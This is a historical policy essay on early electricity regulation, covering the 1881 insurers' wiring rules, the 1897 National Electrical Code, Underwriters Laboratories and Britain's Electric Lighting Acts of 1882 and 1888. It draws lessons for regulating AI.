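# How electricity, radio and the early internet were first regulated, and what that suggests for AI rules

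## What lawmakers could know when they wrote the first rules

Governments began to regulate electric lighting in the 1880s, radio in the early 1900s and internet services in the 1990s. In Britain and the United States, and later in the European Union, they wrote the first rules while people were still working out what each technology was good for. Many of these rules were anticipatory, meaning that lawmakers wrote them before anyone had observed the harm in question or measured it at scale. Legislators now face a similar task with artificial intelligence (AI). How much they can learn from the older cases depends partly on what anyone could have known at the time.

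### General-purpose technologies

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. In the 1990s, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed that such a technology should spread to most sectors, keep improving and so get cheaper for its users, and make new products and processes easier to invent. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), measured electricity and computing against these three criteria using American data. They acknowledge that most technologies meet all three to some extent, so the label is a matter of degree.

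Electricity took decades to spread and to find many of its uses. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882. Twelve years later, by Jovanovic and Rousseau's estimate, electricity supplied about 1 per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. They date the start of the electrical era from that point, a choice they partly admit is arbitrary. By 1929 nearly 70 per cent of American homes had a connection. Textile mills at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts. Machines with their own motors spread widely only after 1915, as did central power grids and household appliances, and the appliances may have helped to bring more women into paid work. British members of parliament voting on the Electric Lighting Act in 1882 could see electric lamps, but nobody could have foreseen these later uses.

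The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists electricity and the internet but not radio, which is also missing from Jovanovic and Rousseau's examples. Radio is a narrower technology, but nearby transmitters interfere with each other, so governments had to decide very early who could use it.

These are the main early rules, in order:

- 1881: The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, published rules for electric wiring.
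- 1882: The British Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act, which set terms for supplying electricity to the public.
- 1897: American insurers, engineers and other trade bodies agreed on a National Electrical Code.
- 1907 onwards: Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electricity companies, and most other states followed.
- 1912: The US Radio Act required transmitting stations to hold a federal licence.
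- 1927: A second US Radio Act created a commission to decide who should get one.
- 1996: Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shielded online services from most liability for what their users post.
- 1998: The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act gave online services conditional protection from copyright claims.
- 2000: The EU's E-Commerce Directive gave conditional protection to intermediaries, the firms that carry or host what other people publish.

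Insurers wrote their rules before the Pearl Street power station opened, and the British Act came a dozen years before electricity began to matter to the typical American factory. Private bodies wrote the wiring rules of 1881 and 1897, and public authorities later gave such rules legal force.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and must be able to change it, but that these conditions rarely hold at the same time. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma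 of control*).

Collingridge's own illustration was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars with little effort, had it known about smog or leaded petrol. Seventy years later everyone knew about both, but change was very hard. Croy restates the argument as a formal dilemma in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In his version, we can either try to control a technology early, by predicting its consequences, or wait and react to them as they unfold. Early control fails because the predictions are unreliable, and late control fails because the technology has become rigid.

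Collingridge argued that mature technologies are rigid mainly because other technologies grow up around them, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling draw further causes from his work. Competitors race to perfect the existing design and stop exploring others, and experts with a stake in it deflect criticism. Scale also contributes to rigidity. Collingridge singled out long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. A power station and its network have most of these features.

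He thought there was a way out of the trap. Since he considered early prediction hopeless, he advised people to choose options that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes show up quickly, do little damage while they last and cost little to undo. The advice is useful for writing laws as well as building machines, but Croy sees a problem with it. Making options easy to correct costs money, and in the early days nobody can say how much to spend. In 1908 no one had the means to monitor air pollution or a reason to think of it. If ignorance were complete, Croy argues, there would be no grounds for preferring the correctable option over any other. Croy thinks prediction is a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was new, but forecasters knew far more about its likely effects than anyone had known about the car in 1908.

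The record of risk regulation since the 1970s supports Croy here. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against that record and finds the tension real but far from crippling. Regulators have done best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process emits known substances that behave in known ways. Control often lagged (millions of dirty cars went on the road before anyone cleaned them up) and then caught up. The article finds more trouble where the risk depends on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Its examples of success, however, come mainly from environmental and safety policy, where the damage usually built up slowly enough to leave time for a response.

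By that reckoning, some of the lawmakers behind the early rules knew more than others. Insurers understood fire long before they dealt with electricity, and a bad wire starts a fire in much the same way in any building. Interference between radio stations was a physical effect that any operator could hear. Lawmakers writing internet rules in 1996 had to predict behaviour, with little evidence of what millions of strangers would publish or what the firms hosting them would choose to do about it.

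Collingridge wrote about technologies, but a law can also become hard to change once firms have invested based on it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty regulation can lock in early designs, and recommends restraint and reliance on general law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also holds that early choices have lasting effects, citing the foundation of the internet, but concludes that policymakers should assess risks early so that safety can shape the first designs. Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that too little regulation may expose a country's citizens to harm, while too much may limit innovation or drive it abroad.

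### Code, licence and safe harbour

A legislature worried about a risk can set requirements in advance or leave injured people to sue afterwards. Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), identifies four considerations that bear on the choice: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The first is hard to apply to a new technology, because the firm may know little more than the government does. The three instruments that lawmakers used most differ in who has to act, when they have to act, and who bears the loss if the rule turns out to be wrong.

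An application-specific code sets detailed technical requirements for one use or kind of installation, such as the wiring of a building. The installer must meet them before anyone switches on the current, and an inspector can then check the work against the code. This suits dangers that people understand well and that are much the same everywhere. If the code requires too much, every installer pays a little extra and passes it on to customers. If it misses a danger, the occupants and their insurer bear the losses from a fire. A less visible drawback is that a firm that must use a prescribed method has little reason to look for a better one. Mistakes in the code are fairly easy to correct as long as somebody keeps revising it, although old buildings usually keep their old wiring.

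A licence is permission that a person or firm must obtain from an authority before operating. Because the applicant cannot start until the authority acts, delay has the same effect as refusal. A wrongful refusal deprives the applicant of its business and the public of a service, and the mistake is hard to count because nobody sees the missing service. A wrongful grant exposes the public to whatever the licensee does. The stakes are higher when the permission is an exclusive franchise, the sole right to serve an area, because customers cannot leave a bad monopoly. Governments usually grant such franchises in return for duties or price control. Close supervision can work very well where a few competent organisations run the whole activity, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives civil aviation as an example. Close supervision also requires the authority to know what to ask for.

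A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects a firm from liability, either outright or as long as the firm meets stated conditions. Davies points out in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (2020) that American judges used the phrase only of actual harbours until the 1950s, and that the copyright provisions of 1998, now a standard example, never use it. When someone sues, a firm relying on a conditional safe harbour will normally have to prove that it met the conditions. If the protection is too broad, injured people bear losses that they could normally sue the firm to recover.

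The economic case for such protection starts with judicial errors. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013) that these errors make lawsuits unpredictable, and that the risk deters firms from entering a market or trying something new. Where society gains more from the activity than the firm does, it may be worth setting safety standards in advance and letting compliance reduce or replace liability. This argument supports protection in return for meeting a standard more than it supports a safe harbour with no conditions.

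Conditional protection can also hurt people who are not party to the bargain. Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, gives an example in *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (Texas Law, 2025). American employers who check new staff against a federal database escape penalties if a worker later proves ineligible to work. The law doesn't tell them to turn away everyone the database fails to list, but some do, and a person with a misspelled name then loses the job. Morse attributes this rigidity partly to the time and training needed to check other documents.

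### Ageing badly and lock-in

Many old rules look odd today, but that is a poor guide to whether they did harm. A rule aged badly if it came to block or misdirect what lawmakers meant it to govern. Lock-in is a narrower problem. A rule was locked in only if people knew it was flawed and the early choice itself blocked change or made it difficult.

These conditions exclude a rule that survives because nobody has noticed its defect. They also exclude a faulty statute that survives because the legislature is too divided to pass anything, unless the statute itself created the firms, investments or habits that now stand in the way. The hardest condition to establish is that the statute created these obstacles, because this requires judging what would have happened under a different first rule. Collingridge's work on entrenchment suggests looking at what people built on top of the rule and what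 it would cost them to rebuild.

A rule can age badly without being locked in, as a case from Texas schools shows. In 2004 the state education agency told school districts that it would not raise an audit flag so long as special education students made up no more than 8.5 per cent of their pupils. Over the next decade, Texas Law reports, the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 per cent. A figure meant to guide audits had begun to affect decisions about children. But the agency could still drop the rule once its fault came to light, and did so in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

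A rule can also last a long time without being locked in. In 1959 the US Congress restricted the pressure that unions could put on an employer's customers and suppliers, but exempted the garment industry so that unions there could fight sweatshops. The exemption is still law, though Davies describes how courts have since qualified it, holding for example that a union relying on it must represent its own members fairly. It has lasted because sweatshops remain a concern in the industry.

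## Wiring rules and product testing for electricity

### The insurers' rules of 1881

The first electric lights that fire insurers dealt with were mostly arc lamps, in which current crosses a gap between two carbon rods that burn in the open air and shed hot fragments. Thomas Edison wanted insurers to treat his incandescent bulb differently. It had only just come on the market, and its filament was sealed in glass. In May 1881 he wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, a textbook for stage crews, quotes the letter and adds that New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year.

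On 19 October 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters adopted a standard of five rules for incandescent and arc lamps. Wires needed 50 per cent more conductivity than the lamps required, because a wire that is too thin for its current heats up. Installers had to doubly insulate the wires, keep them at least 2½ inches apart for incandescent lamps and 8 inches for arc lamps, and leave them where an inspector could see them. Arc lamps needed glass globes, closed at the bottom to catch falling carbon. Any building supplied with current from outside needed a shut-off where the wires came in.

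Anyone who wanted electric light also had to apply for permission, listing the lamps, giving an electrician's estimate of the current and enclosing at least three feet of the wire. The Board had no legal power to demand this, but an owner who ignored it risked losing fire insurance. Insurers also later charged less for buildings that complied, although the 1881 text does not mention premiums.

Fire losses help explain why insurers acted before governments did. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), a short history by a former secretary of the committee that writes today's wiring code, reports that the Factory Mutual insurance companies found electrical fires in 23 of 65 New England mills. The 65 were presumably only the mills with electric light, since the companies insured some $700 million of property by 1896, which suggests they covered many more mills. Because the insurers saw fires in about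 a third of these mills and paid for the damage, they learned quickly. The 1881 rules therefore only partly anticipated the danger, since fires had already begun.

The Edison Electric Light Co resented being lumped in with arc lamps. In a January 1882 bulletin, it blamed arc-lamp fires for prejudicing insurers and correctly predicted that the New York rules would become national. The National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted them that year, and Boston's insurers issued a similar set a month later, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999), which reprints a 1950 account by the insurance official Jim Lynett.

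### The New York wire deaths and Edison's proposed ban

These rules dealt with the inside of insured buildings. In the streets of New York, telegraph, telephone and lighting companies hung their wires close together. Some of the wires carried thousands of volts, and their insulation decayed outdoors. A telegraph wire that touched a lighting wire could become just as deadly. In October 1889 a Western Union lineman, John Feeks, died on the wires above a Manhattan street while a crowd watched. Days later the mayor put a resolution to the city's Board of Electrical Control that cited "numerous deaths" in the previous thirty days as proof that the companies were too slow to bury their wires.

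Burying the wires was already city policy before these deaths, as the mayor's complaint about the pace shows, although some modern accounts describe it as the city's response to them. The deaths gave him a reason to enforce the policy. Lighting companies went to court to protect their wires, and for part of that winter much of the city's electric lighting was off.

In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, an article of November 1889, Edison argued that burying electric wires would make them more dangerous. He wrote that no known insulation could hold a high voltage for long, that damp and gas would get into the conduits, and that faults would pass the dangerous current to neighbouring wires and so into people's homes. He proposed to limit the voltage and send inspectors to enforce the limit, as New York already did with steam boilers. He would have allowed 600 or 700 volts of continuous current,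 which flows in one direction. He could not name a safe voltage for alternating current, which keeps reversing direction, and he added: "My personal desire would be to prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents."

Edison had a large commercial interest in the answer. His company sold direct current in New York at no more than 220 volts, while its main rival, George Westinghouse, sold alternating current. Edison disclosed that his company had bought the patents for an alternating system over his protest, and he denied wanting a monopoly.

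Some of Edison's evidence was good. He cited the French scientist d'Arsonval, who had found that alternating current was more dangerous to animals than continuous current at the same average voltage. Later research on electric shock found the same for the frequencies used in public supplies. But Edison also cited "nearly one hundred deaths" without saying where or when they happened or which current caused them. By his own account, most victims of such accidents worked for lighting and telegraph companies. He also considered continuous current deadly at the 2,000 volts or more used in many arc-lighting circuits, so a ban on alternating current alone would have left those wires in place.

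The idea failed largely because it would have been expensive. The power a wire delivers equals the voltage times the current, and the heat it wastes rises with the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, which wastes a hundredth as much heat in the same wire. A company can then reach distant customers through thinner, cheaper copper wire. Alternating current made this practical because a transformer, which does not work on direct current, could lower the voltage again at the customer's building.

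Edison wrote that his rivals used high voltage "solely to reduce investment in copper wire and real estate". In his example, forty arc lamps on one circuit needed 2,000 volts. Splitting them into four circuits of ten would cut the voltage to 500 but take two and a half times as much copper. He thought the companies should spend the money and build more stations, each serving a small district. That might have worked in lower Manhattan, but towns with scattered customers would have had an expensive supply or none.

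No public body could impose the ban either. Edison complained that nobody in New York seemed sure who had the authority to act, and he praised Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 for giving safety powers to one department, the Board of Trade. The ban lost its main backer in 1892, when Edison's company merged into General Electric, which sold alternating-current equipment itself. A year later Westinghouse lit the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago with alternating current, and UL Research Institutes' *Our History* records no major electrical fire there.

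### The conference of March 1896

By the 1890s there were too many codes for wiring inside buildings. The National Electric Light Association, the lighting companies' trade body, had tried to settle on one in 1890. Its delegates met fourteen insurance organisations and the big electrical manufacturers at Cape May, New Jersey, where they set up a joint bureau, and they had a code ready the following year. The bureau's president, who came from the insurance industry, never convened it again, and the insurers went on revising the rules without the electrical companies. By 1896, Earley writes, the country had five incompatible codes.

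The lighting companies tried again in New York on 18 and 19 March 1896. The minutes of this National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules list 22 people, one of them twice, which may be why later histories give the number as 23. Insurers attended, along with delegates from the associations of electrical engineers, architects, fire engineers and street railways. General Electric, Westinghouse, American Bell Telephone and two telegraph companies also sent representatives. No one represented the federal government or any state, and Morris Mead of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity attended only as a guest. The chairman was William Hammer of the National Electric Light Association, whose committee had called the meeting.

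Each delegate received a booklet that set the rival codes side by side. For the thick copper wire known as 0000, two American codes allowed 175 amperes and the third, from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, allowed 218. Arthur Kennelly, an engineer whose measurements were the basis for the lower limit, explained that at 175 amperes the wire would get no more than 18°F above its normal temperature. That left a margin of about 50 per cent before the wire became too hot to hold, and many installers thought such a large margin wasted copper. Kennelly and S. D. Greene of General Electric wanted the code to state a maximum temperature rise, so that people could see the reason for the current limits.

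Alfred Stone, an architect, asked whether manufacturers should belong to the conference. The delegates decided that manufacturers could speak but not vote on rules. A committee of seven drafted the rules. Three members came from insurance, one each came from the lighting and street-railway associations, and the other two were an engineer and an architect. Earley reports that the draft went to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. Delegates from nine national associations then voted unanimously to recommend the resulting rules to their members.

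### What the 1897 code required

The first National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* (1897) contained 72 numbered rules. Its opening advice was that wires, "however well insulated, should always be treated as bare". Many of the rules were very specific:

- **Arc lamps:** "No broken or cracked globes to be used." A cracked globe could let burning carbon fall on cloth or paper.
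- **Indoor wires at up to 300 volts:** "Must never be fastened with staples." A metal staple can cut through the covering and let current leak into damp wood or across to the next wire.
- **Hanging lamps:** The electrician had to knot the cord above and below so that the knots held the lamp's weight, "that the strain may be taken from the joints and binding screws". A connection that works loose can spark.

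The code used fuses and voltage limits to deal with faults that nobody could see. A fuse is a strip of metal that melts and cuts the circuit when the current gets too high. The code required a fuse rated no higher than the current its wire could safely carry, so that the fuse would melt before the wire overheated. It also barred circuits above 3,000 volts from ordinary buildings. This limit was far looser than the one Edison had wanted, and it left alternating current legal. The code even advised electricians to lay out continuous-current wiring so that an owner could switch to alternating current later.

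For the disputed 0000 wire, the committee allowed 210 amperes with rubber insulation and 312 with weatherproof insulation. A note explained that the lower limit was meant to keep heat from slowly spoiling the rubber, and that the committee did not fear the rubber would catch fire. At the conference, the architect Stone had asked whether heat might damage insulation, and Kennelly had known of no such danger at temperatures a bare hand could stand. The committee evidently took Stone's worry seriously.

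Many rules called for "approved" materials, so someone had to decide which materials qualified. To pass the code's test, rubber-covered wire had to show an insulation resistance of one megohm per mile after two weeks in water, three days in lime water and then three minutes at 550 volts. The back pages listed some thirty wires by brand name that met the standard, along with acceptable insulating materials such as glass, slate and porcelain. Anyone who wanted another substance accepted had to send it for testing before putting it on the market.

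### Merrill's laboratory and the approved list

Testing on that scale needed a laboratory. William Merrill, an electrical engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked as an inspector for Boston's fire insurers and had urged them to test new equipment before it reached the public, but they refused. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, insurers were thinking of refusing to cover the Chicago fairgrounds, where miles of new wiring ran behind walls of plaster and jute, and they brought Merrill in to inspect the wiring. They wrote the policies partly because of his inspections.

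Some of the insurers and manufacturers Merrill met there backed a small testing bureau above a Chicago fire patrol station, which began with $350 of equipment. Its first test report, dated 24 March 1894, dealt with an asbestos paper sold as a fireproof insulator. Merrill found that it was fireproof but not an insulator. In 1895 the bureau ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, and in 1901 he incorporated it as Underwriters Laboratories.

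A supplement to the 1899 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* listed the fittings that inspectors would accept, so electricians could check before buying. Manufacturers therefore had a strong commercial reason to get their products on the list, although no law required it. Some proposals for testing and insuring AI systems now copy this arrangement.

Underwriters Laboratories began putting labels on individual products in 1906. Makers sent in samples and paid for the test whether or not the product passed, and about half passed. Inspectors then visited the factory to check that later batches matched the sample. By 1923 the organisation was issuing fifty million labels a month. Charging for every test removed one incentive to pass products that should have failed, but the laboratory still depended on makers' fees and had reason to keep their business.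 To counter this, Merrill gave panels of outside experts, many of them insurance men, the power to review his engineers' findings.

### From insurers' code to city and state law

An insurer could refuse a policy, but it had no power over an owner who didn't want one. Mead told the 1896 conference that he would not put the rules on a basis of "Please, will you", and that cities should enforce them by ordinance. Pittsburgh already did this with rules the insurers had written. Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. William Brophy, who spoke about the work of Boston's wire department, said public enforcement mattered because, although established contractors gave him little trouble, others did cheap, bad work and hid it from both the insurers and the city.

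Cities could also act on wires that were not part of any insured building. Boston's Wire Department estimated that about 14,000 fixtures for carrying wires stood on roofs in the city centre in 1894, and later reported that fewer than a tenth of them remained.

Other cities and states adopted the code over the following decades, and the rival insurers also accepted it. By 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies' *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus* included the National Electrical Code. The code still has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, took it over in 1911. IEEE's *National electric code*, a guide from the engineers' professional society, describes the present system, in which committees revise the text every three years after taking public proposals and comments.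 Because the text is private, they can do this without waiting for a legislature, which is one reason the code stayed revisable.

Revising the rules also cost the industry money. At the 1896 conference, C. H. Wilmerding, president of the National Electric Light Association, complained that lighting companies often had to throw out stock because the rules had changed. He still wanted a standing committee to keep the rules current, saying that "we cannot make a rule today that will last for twenty years".

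### Did the code prevent fires and deaths?

Wiring rules and product testing probably made electricity safer, but nobody has produced figures that show by how much. Earley and Lynett both helped run the system and credit it with protecting life and property, but neither counts electrical fires before and after 1897. The figure of 23 fires in 65 mills comes from a single group of insurers in the first years of electric light, and there is no later figure to compare it with. Edison's count of a hundred deaths gives no dates. A simple count of fires would mislead because far more buildings had electricity in 1920 than in 1895. A fair test would need the number of fires per wired building, and would have to separate the effect of the rules from that of better wire and better-trained electricians.

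The best evidence that the rules reduced fire losses is indirect. Insurers, who paid for fires out of their own funds, also paid for inspectors, tests and new editions of the rules for decades. They would have had little reason to do so if the rules made no difference to their losses. This argument applies to fires in insured property and is much weaker for electric shock.

### Where the code was weak

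Industry had a large part in writing the rules, even though manufacturers had no vote. For example, several delegates at the 1896 conference wanted covers on bus bars, the heavy copper strips that carry current across a switchboard, at least on high-voltage boards. Brophy said Boston could not permit a device that endangered life. Station engineers replied that covers would be inconvenient, and Merrill himself pointed out that 80 per cent of the country's plants had bare bars and would be hard to change. The 1897 code allowed bare metal at any voltage.

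Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned the same meeting that costly standards would "stagnate the whole business", as he believed the Board of Trade's rules had done in London. He was out of date on at least the heating of wires, since the Board of Trade's newest rules let a wire get 30°F hotter than normal, while the American codes allowed rises of 18°F and 25°F.

The insurers held three of the seven drafting seats and had their own money at risk, and the final text was stricter than some of the industry wanted, so "regulatory capture" would be too strong a term. But the committee left existing practice unchanged on a danger to power-station workers.

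Adoption was also uneven, and still is. A federal Bureau of Standards report on electricity in mines listed laws on the subject in only six states and a proposed code in a seventh, Pennsylvania. The great majority of states now use some edition of the National Electrical Code, but according to IEEE, some places keep older editions and many add their own amendments. As a result, a house wired legally in one state may not meet the law in another.

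The largest gaps were in risks that fire insurance did not cover, such as the death of a lineman. The 1897 code included some protection against shock, such as an insulated platform around high-voltage machines. But the Bureau of Standards did not publish its rules for people who work on or near live lines until August 1914, a quarter of a century after Feeks died.

Asbestos is a similar case. After Merrill's first test, the laboratory began testing building materials, and Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that it and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos resisted fire very well, and the authorised history credits it with saving many lives. It also killed people who breathed in its dust while mining it, making products from it or removing it from buildings. Fire insurers received no claims for these deaths, so they could not learn of the danger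 from their claims.

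## Permission to sell electricity in Britain and the United States

A company that wanted to supply a whole district from one power station had to run its cables along streets it didn't own, so it needed permission from whoever controlled them. In Britain, Parliament set the terms in a national law of 1882. In the United States, each city granted its own franchises until, from about 1907, most states gave the job to a commission. Lawmakers in both countries feared that the seller would become a monopoly. Britain let the town buy the business cheaply after some years, while American states let the company keep the business and limited its prices.

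### The Electric Lighting Act of 1882

In 1879 a House of Commons committee decided that it was too early for a general law on electric lighting. Parliament only let seven towns borrow money for experiments, usually up to £5,000 each. Gordon's essay *The State and Electrical Distribution*, from about 1890, describes how electric companies, gas companies and town councils had all submitted bills asking for powers of their own by early 1882, and the government responded with a single bill for the whole country. Gordon was well informed, having worked in electricity supply since it began in Britain, but far from neutral, since he was writing for a collection of essays against socialism.

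Ministers were thinking of the gas and water companies. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, Lord Sudeley told the House of Lords that these companies had not always used their powers to benefit consumers, and that price, quality and quantity had all suffered. He also wanted to spare new firms the £10,000 or £20,000 that getting a private Act through Parliament could cost.

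Under the 1882 Act, the Board of Trade could grant two kinds of permission. A licence lasted up to seven years and required the consent of the local authority. A provisional order did not require that consent and could run for any length of time, but Parliament had to confirm it, and a town that objected could oppose it there. The holder had to treat customers equally, let them use any lamp they liked and follow the Board's safety rules. The Act put no limit on profits.

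Town councils could get the same powers and raise the money from local taxes. If a company got them first, section 27 let the council force it, after 21 years, to sell whatever part of the business lay in the council's area. The price was the market value of the land, buildings and plant in their condition at that time, and an arbitrator would decide it if the two sides disagreed. The company received nothing for goodwill (its reputation and customers) or future profits. A council that didn't buy then got another chance every seven years.

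The council could therefore wait to see how the business turned out, then buy a success at the price of used machinery or leave a failure to the shareholders. Gordon called this "heads they win, tails you lose". Lord Salisbury, a Conservative, made the same complaint in the Lords, adding that the public would suffer most if companies stayed away. Ministers replied that nobody could confiscate a business that did not yet exist. The Lord Chancellor said one company was ready to make 95 applications as soon as the bill passed, and Sudeley promised that the government would alter the terms if they failed to encourage supply.

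The government's precedent was the Tramways Act of 1870, which also let towns buy tramways after 21 years at the value of the plant. Gordon thought this was a poor comparison because people needed no persuading to try a penny tram ride, while electric light was new, cost more than gas and required each customer to pay for wiring first. A town that bought a tramway also could not run the trams for profit, so the old company had a good chance of leasing the line back, which an electricity company did not have under the 1882 Act.

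The 21 years were a compromise. The first bill allowed seven, a Commons committee raised this to 15, and the Lords raised it again. (In 1886 Lord Rayleigh gave the middle figure as 14, but the debates of 1882 have 15.) Joseph Chamberlain, the president of the Board of Trade, explained why he had changed his mind (Hansard, 14 August 1882). He said the committee had expected small trials that might light a street or a few houses, but a few months later companies were planning installations that could cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. He doubted that 15 years would be enough to pay for them. Lewis Dillwyn, the member for Swansea, objected that the whole science of electric lighting was less than 15 years old, and that such a long monopoly would hold up improvements.

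### What the purchase clause did to an investment

An investor who expects nothing back when the term ends has to recover the whole sum from income before then. If P is the money invested, r the yearly interest rate and n the number of years left, the income needed each year, A, is:

A = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

With £100,000 invested at 6 per cent and no value left at the end, the formula gives these yearly figures:

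| | Term of 21 years | Term of 42 years |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 invested at the start | £8,500 | £6,570 |
| £100,000 added after 15 years | £20,300 | £7,570 |

Interest makes up £6,000 of each payment. The rest goes into a sinking fund, money set aside every year to replace the capital. At the start of a 21-year term the fund needs about £2,500 a year, compared with £570 for a 42-year term. According to an article in *The Times* that Gordon quoted, a larger sinking fund made electricity more expensive, which made it harder to compete with gas and left fewer districts worth supplying.

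The greater difficulty came later in the term. In 1886 Rayleigh introduced a bill to replace the purchase clause. According to Hansard, he argued that nobody would put up all the money for an experimental business at once. A company would start small and go back to investors as it grew, but once much of the term had passed, nobody would lend to it. In the example, money added with six years left has to earn more than a fifth of its value every year. A company in that position would put off extending its cables or buying better machines, just when its early years had shown it what to improve.

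Assuming that nothing is left at the end is too harsh, since the council had to pay for the plant. The Earl of Crawford told the Lords in 1882 that machinery lost half its value within three weeks of use. If the company could count on recovering the other half, the yearly figure for a 21-year term falls from £8,500 to about £7,250. The figure for money added after 15 years falls from £20,300 to about £13,200, which is still more than twice the interest.

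### Fifty-nine orders and no supply

In February 1888 an MP asked how many companies had used their powers. Sir Michael Hicks-Beach, who by then ran the Board of Trade, replied that it had granted 59 provisional orders and five licences to companies, and 15 orders and two licences to local authorities. According to Hansard, he added that the Board knew of no case in which anyone was using them. By Gordon's count, companies had received 55 of these orders in 1883, and three years later only one, for Birmingham, was still in force, though nobody had built anything under it.

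A few towns still had a public supply. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) describes several companies that avoided the Act. Local authorities' powers rested on their control of the streets, so a company that strung its wires from roof to roof did not need an order. Robert Hammond, an engineer and promoter, had started small supplies in Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton in 1882. In Liverpool, two engineers set up a company in January 1883 and ran cables over the rooftops to hotels, theatres and homes. It doubled its capital in 1887 and asked for official permission only in 1888. The Act thus favoured overhead wires, while New York was trying to put its wires underground.

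In the Lords debate of March 1888, also reported in Hansard, supporters of a new bill said that 120 electric light companies in the United States were paying dividends of 6 to 14 per cent, and that the German and Austrian empires had more than 600 local companies. Salisbury, now prime minister, reminded the House that he had predicted the failure. But he said Parliament had made "exceedingly bad bargains" with the gas and water companies, so some caution had been reasonable. A peer who had defended the 1882 terms said he had called them an experiment at the time.

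The Electric Lighting Act of 1888 raised the term to 42 years, with further chances to buy every ten years after that, but kept the same principle for setting the price. Kennedy and Delargy describe the new terms as a sale as a going concern. Gordon, who sets out the sections, reports only one small change to the valuation, which was that arbitrators now had to consider that the plant was in place and ready to work. Hansard for April 1888 supports Gordon. Lord Thurlow, whose bill it was, agreed to leave out the word "goodwill" because the Commons would not pass the bill with it in. Thurlow feared that without a generous price the owners would skimp on upkeep in their last years.

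The 1888 Act also made permission harder to get by requiring the local authority's consent to a provisional order, which the 1882 Act had not done. The Board of Trade could waive consent if it saw good reason, but Gordon found that it had granted no orders without written consent in the latest session of Parliament. Many councils owned the local gasworks and had borrowed heavily to build them. In Barrow-in-Furness, the council owned the gas supply and told the Board that nobody there wanted electric light. The company seeking the order had canvassed the town and found enough customers to justify a power station, but the Board refused the order.

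### Share crash, cheap gas or the Act

Gordon and most of the industry blamed the Act for the lost years. Kennedy and Delargy considered a financial scandal the main cause. In 1882 investors paid £2.2 million for shares in 39 electrical ventures, far more than any other country had raised. About half went to Anglo-American Brush, which held the rights to an American arc-lighting system, and to the 16 local companies that had bought rights from it. In August Brush's directors used the cash from those sales to pay shareholders a special dividend of 100 per cent, and gave themselves bonuses. In December they asked shareholders for more money to repay undisclosed loans. The shares collapsed, and the local companies lost both the support they had paid for and their own investors. All but one had gone into liquidation by the end of 1885.

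The crash and the Act came within months of each other, so it is hard to separate their effects. Equipment makers did not need permission to build dynamos, and no council could force them to sell their businesses, yet they too found it almost impossible to raise money. Hammond had backed a better generator than Brush's but still could not find investors, and he wound up his company in 1885. The Act could have hurt these makers indirectly, because they sold some of their equipment to supply companies, but the general distrust of electrical shares seems the better explanation.

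Kennedy and Delargy's figures for share issues also suggest that the Act discouraged investment. Electricity supply companies founded after the crash raised about £126,000 from 1883 to 1886, and about £995,000 in 1887 and 1888, when investors first expected the longer term and then got it. Several of these companies had been waiting for the change. The new law does not account for the whole rise, because the economy was recovering and time had passed since the Brush scandal. But a rise that large, concentrated in the kind of company the purchase clause threatened, is hard to explain without the new law. Kennedy and Delargy conclude that the Act "undeniably inhibited" electrification, although they warn against exaggerating its effect.

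The argument that investors had misjudged the purchase clause is less persuasive. Seventeen supply companies sold out to their local authorities before 1914, and their investors earned an average of 11.1 per cent a year, weighted by the size of the investment. Only one of the sales, in Winchester, was compulsory. But these results mostly date from the 1890s and later, when many councils had become keen to buy a working business. Liverpool's council even agreed to pay for the company as a going concern, at £405,000 for shares with a face value of £250,000. An investor in 1883 could not have known that councils would be so generous, and had to judge by the wording of section 27.

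Cheap gas is the third explanation. Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* reports that London's largest gas company charged 79 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1883, while New Yorkers paid $2.25. Electric companies in London therefore had to compete with much cheaper gas than those in New York did.

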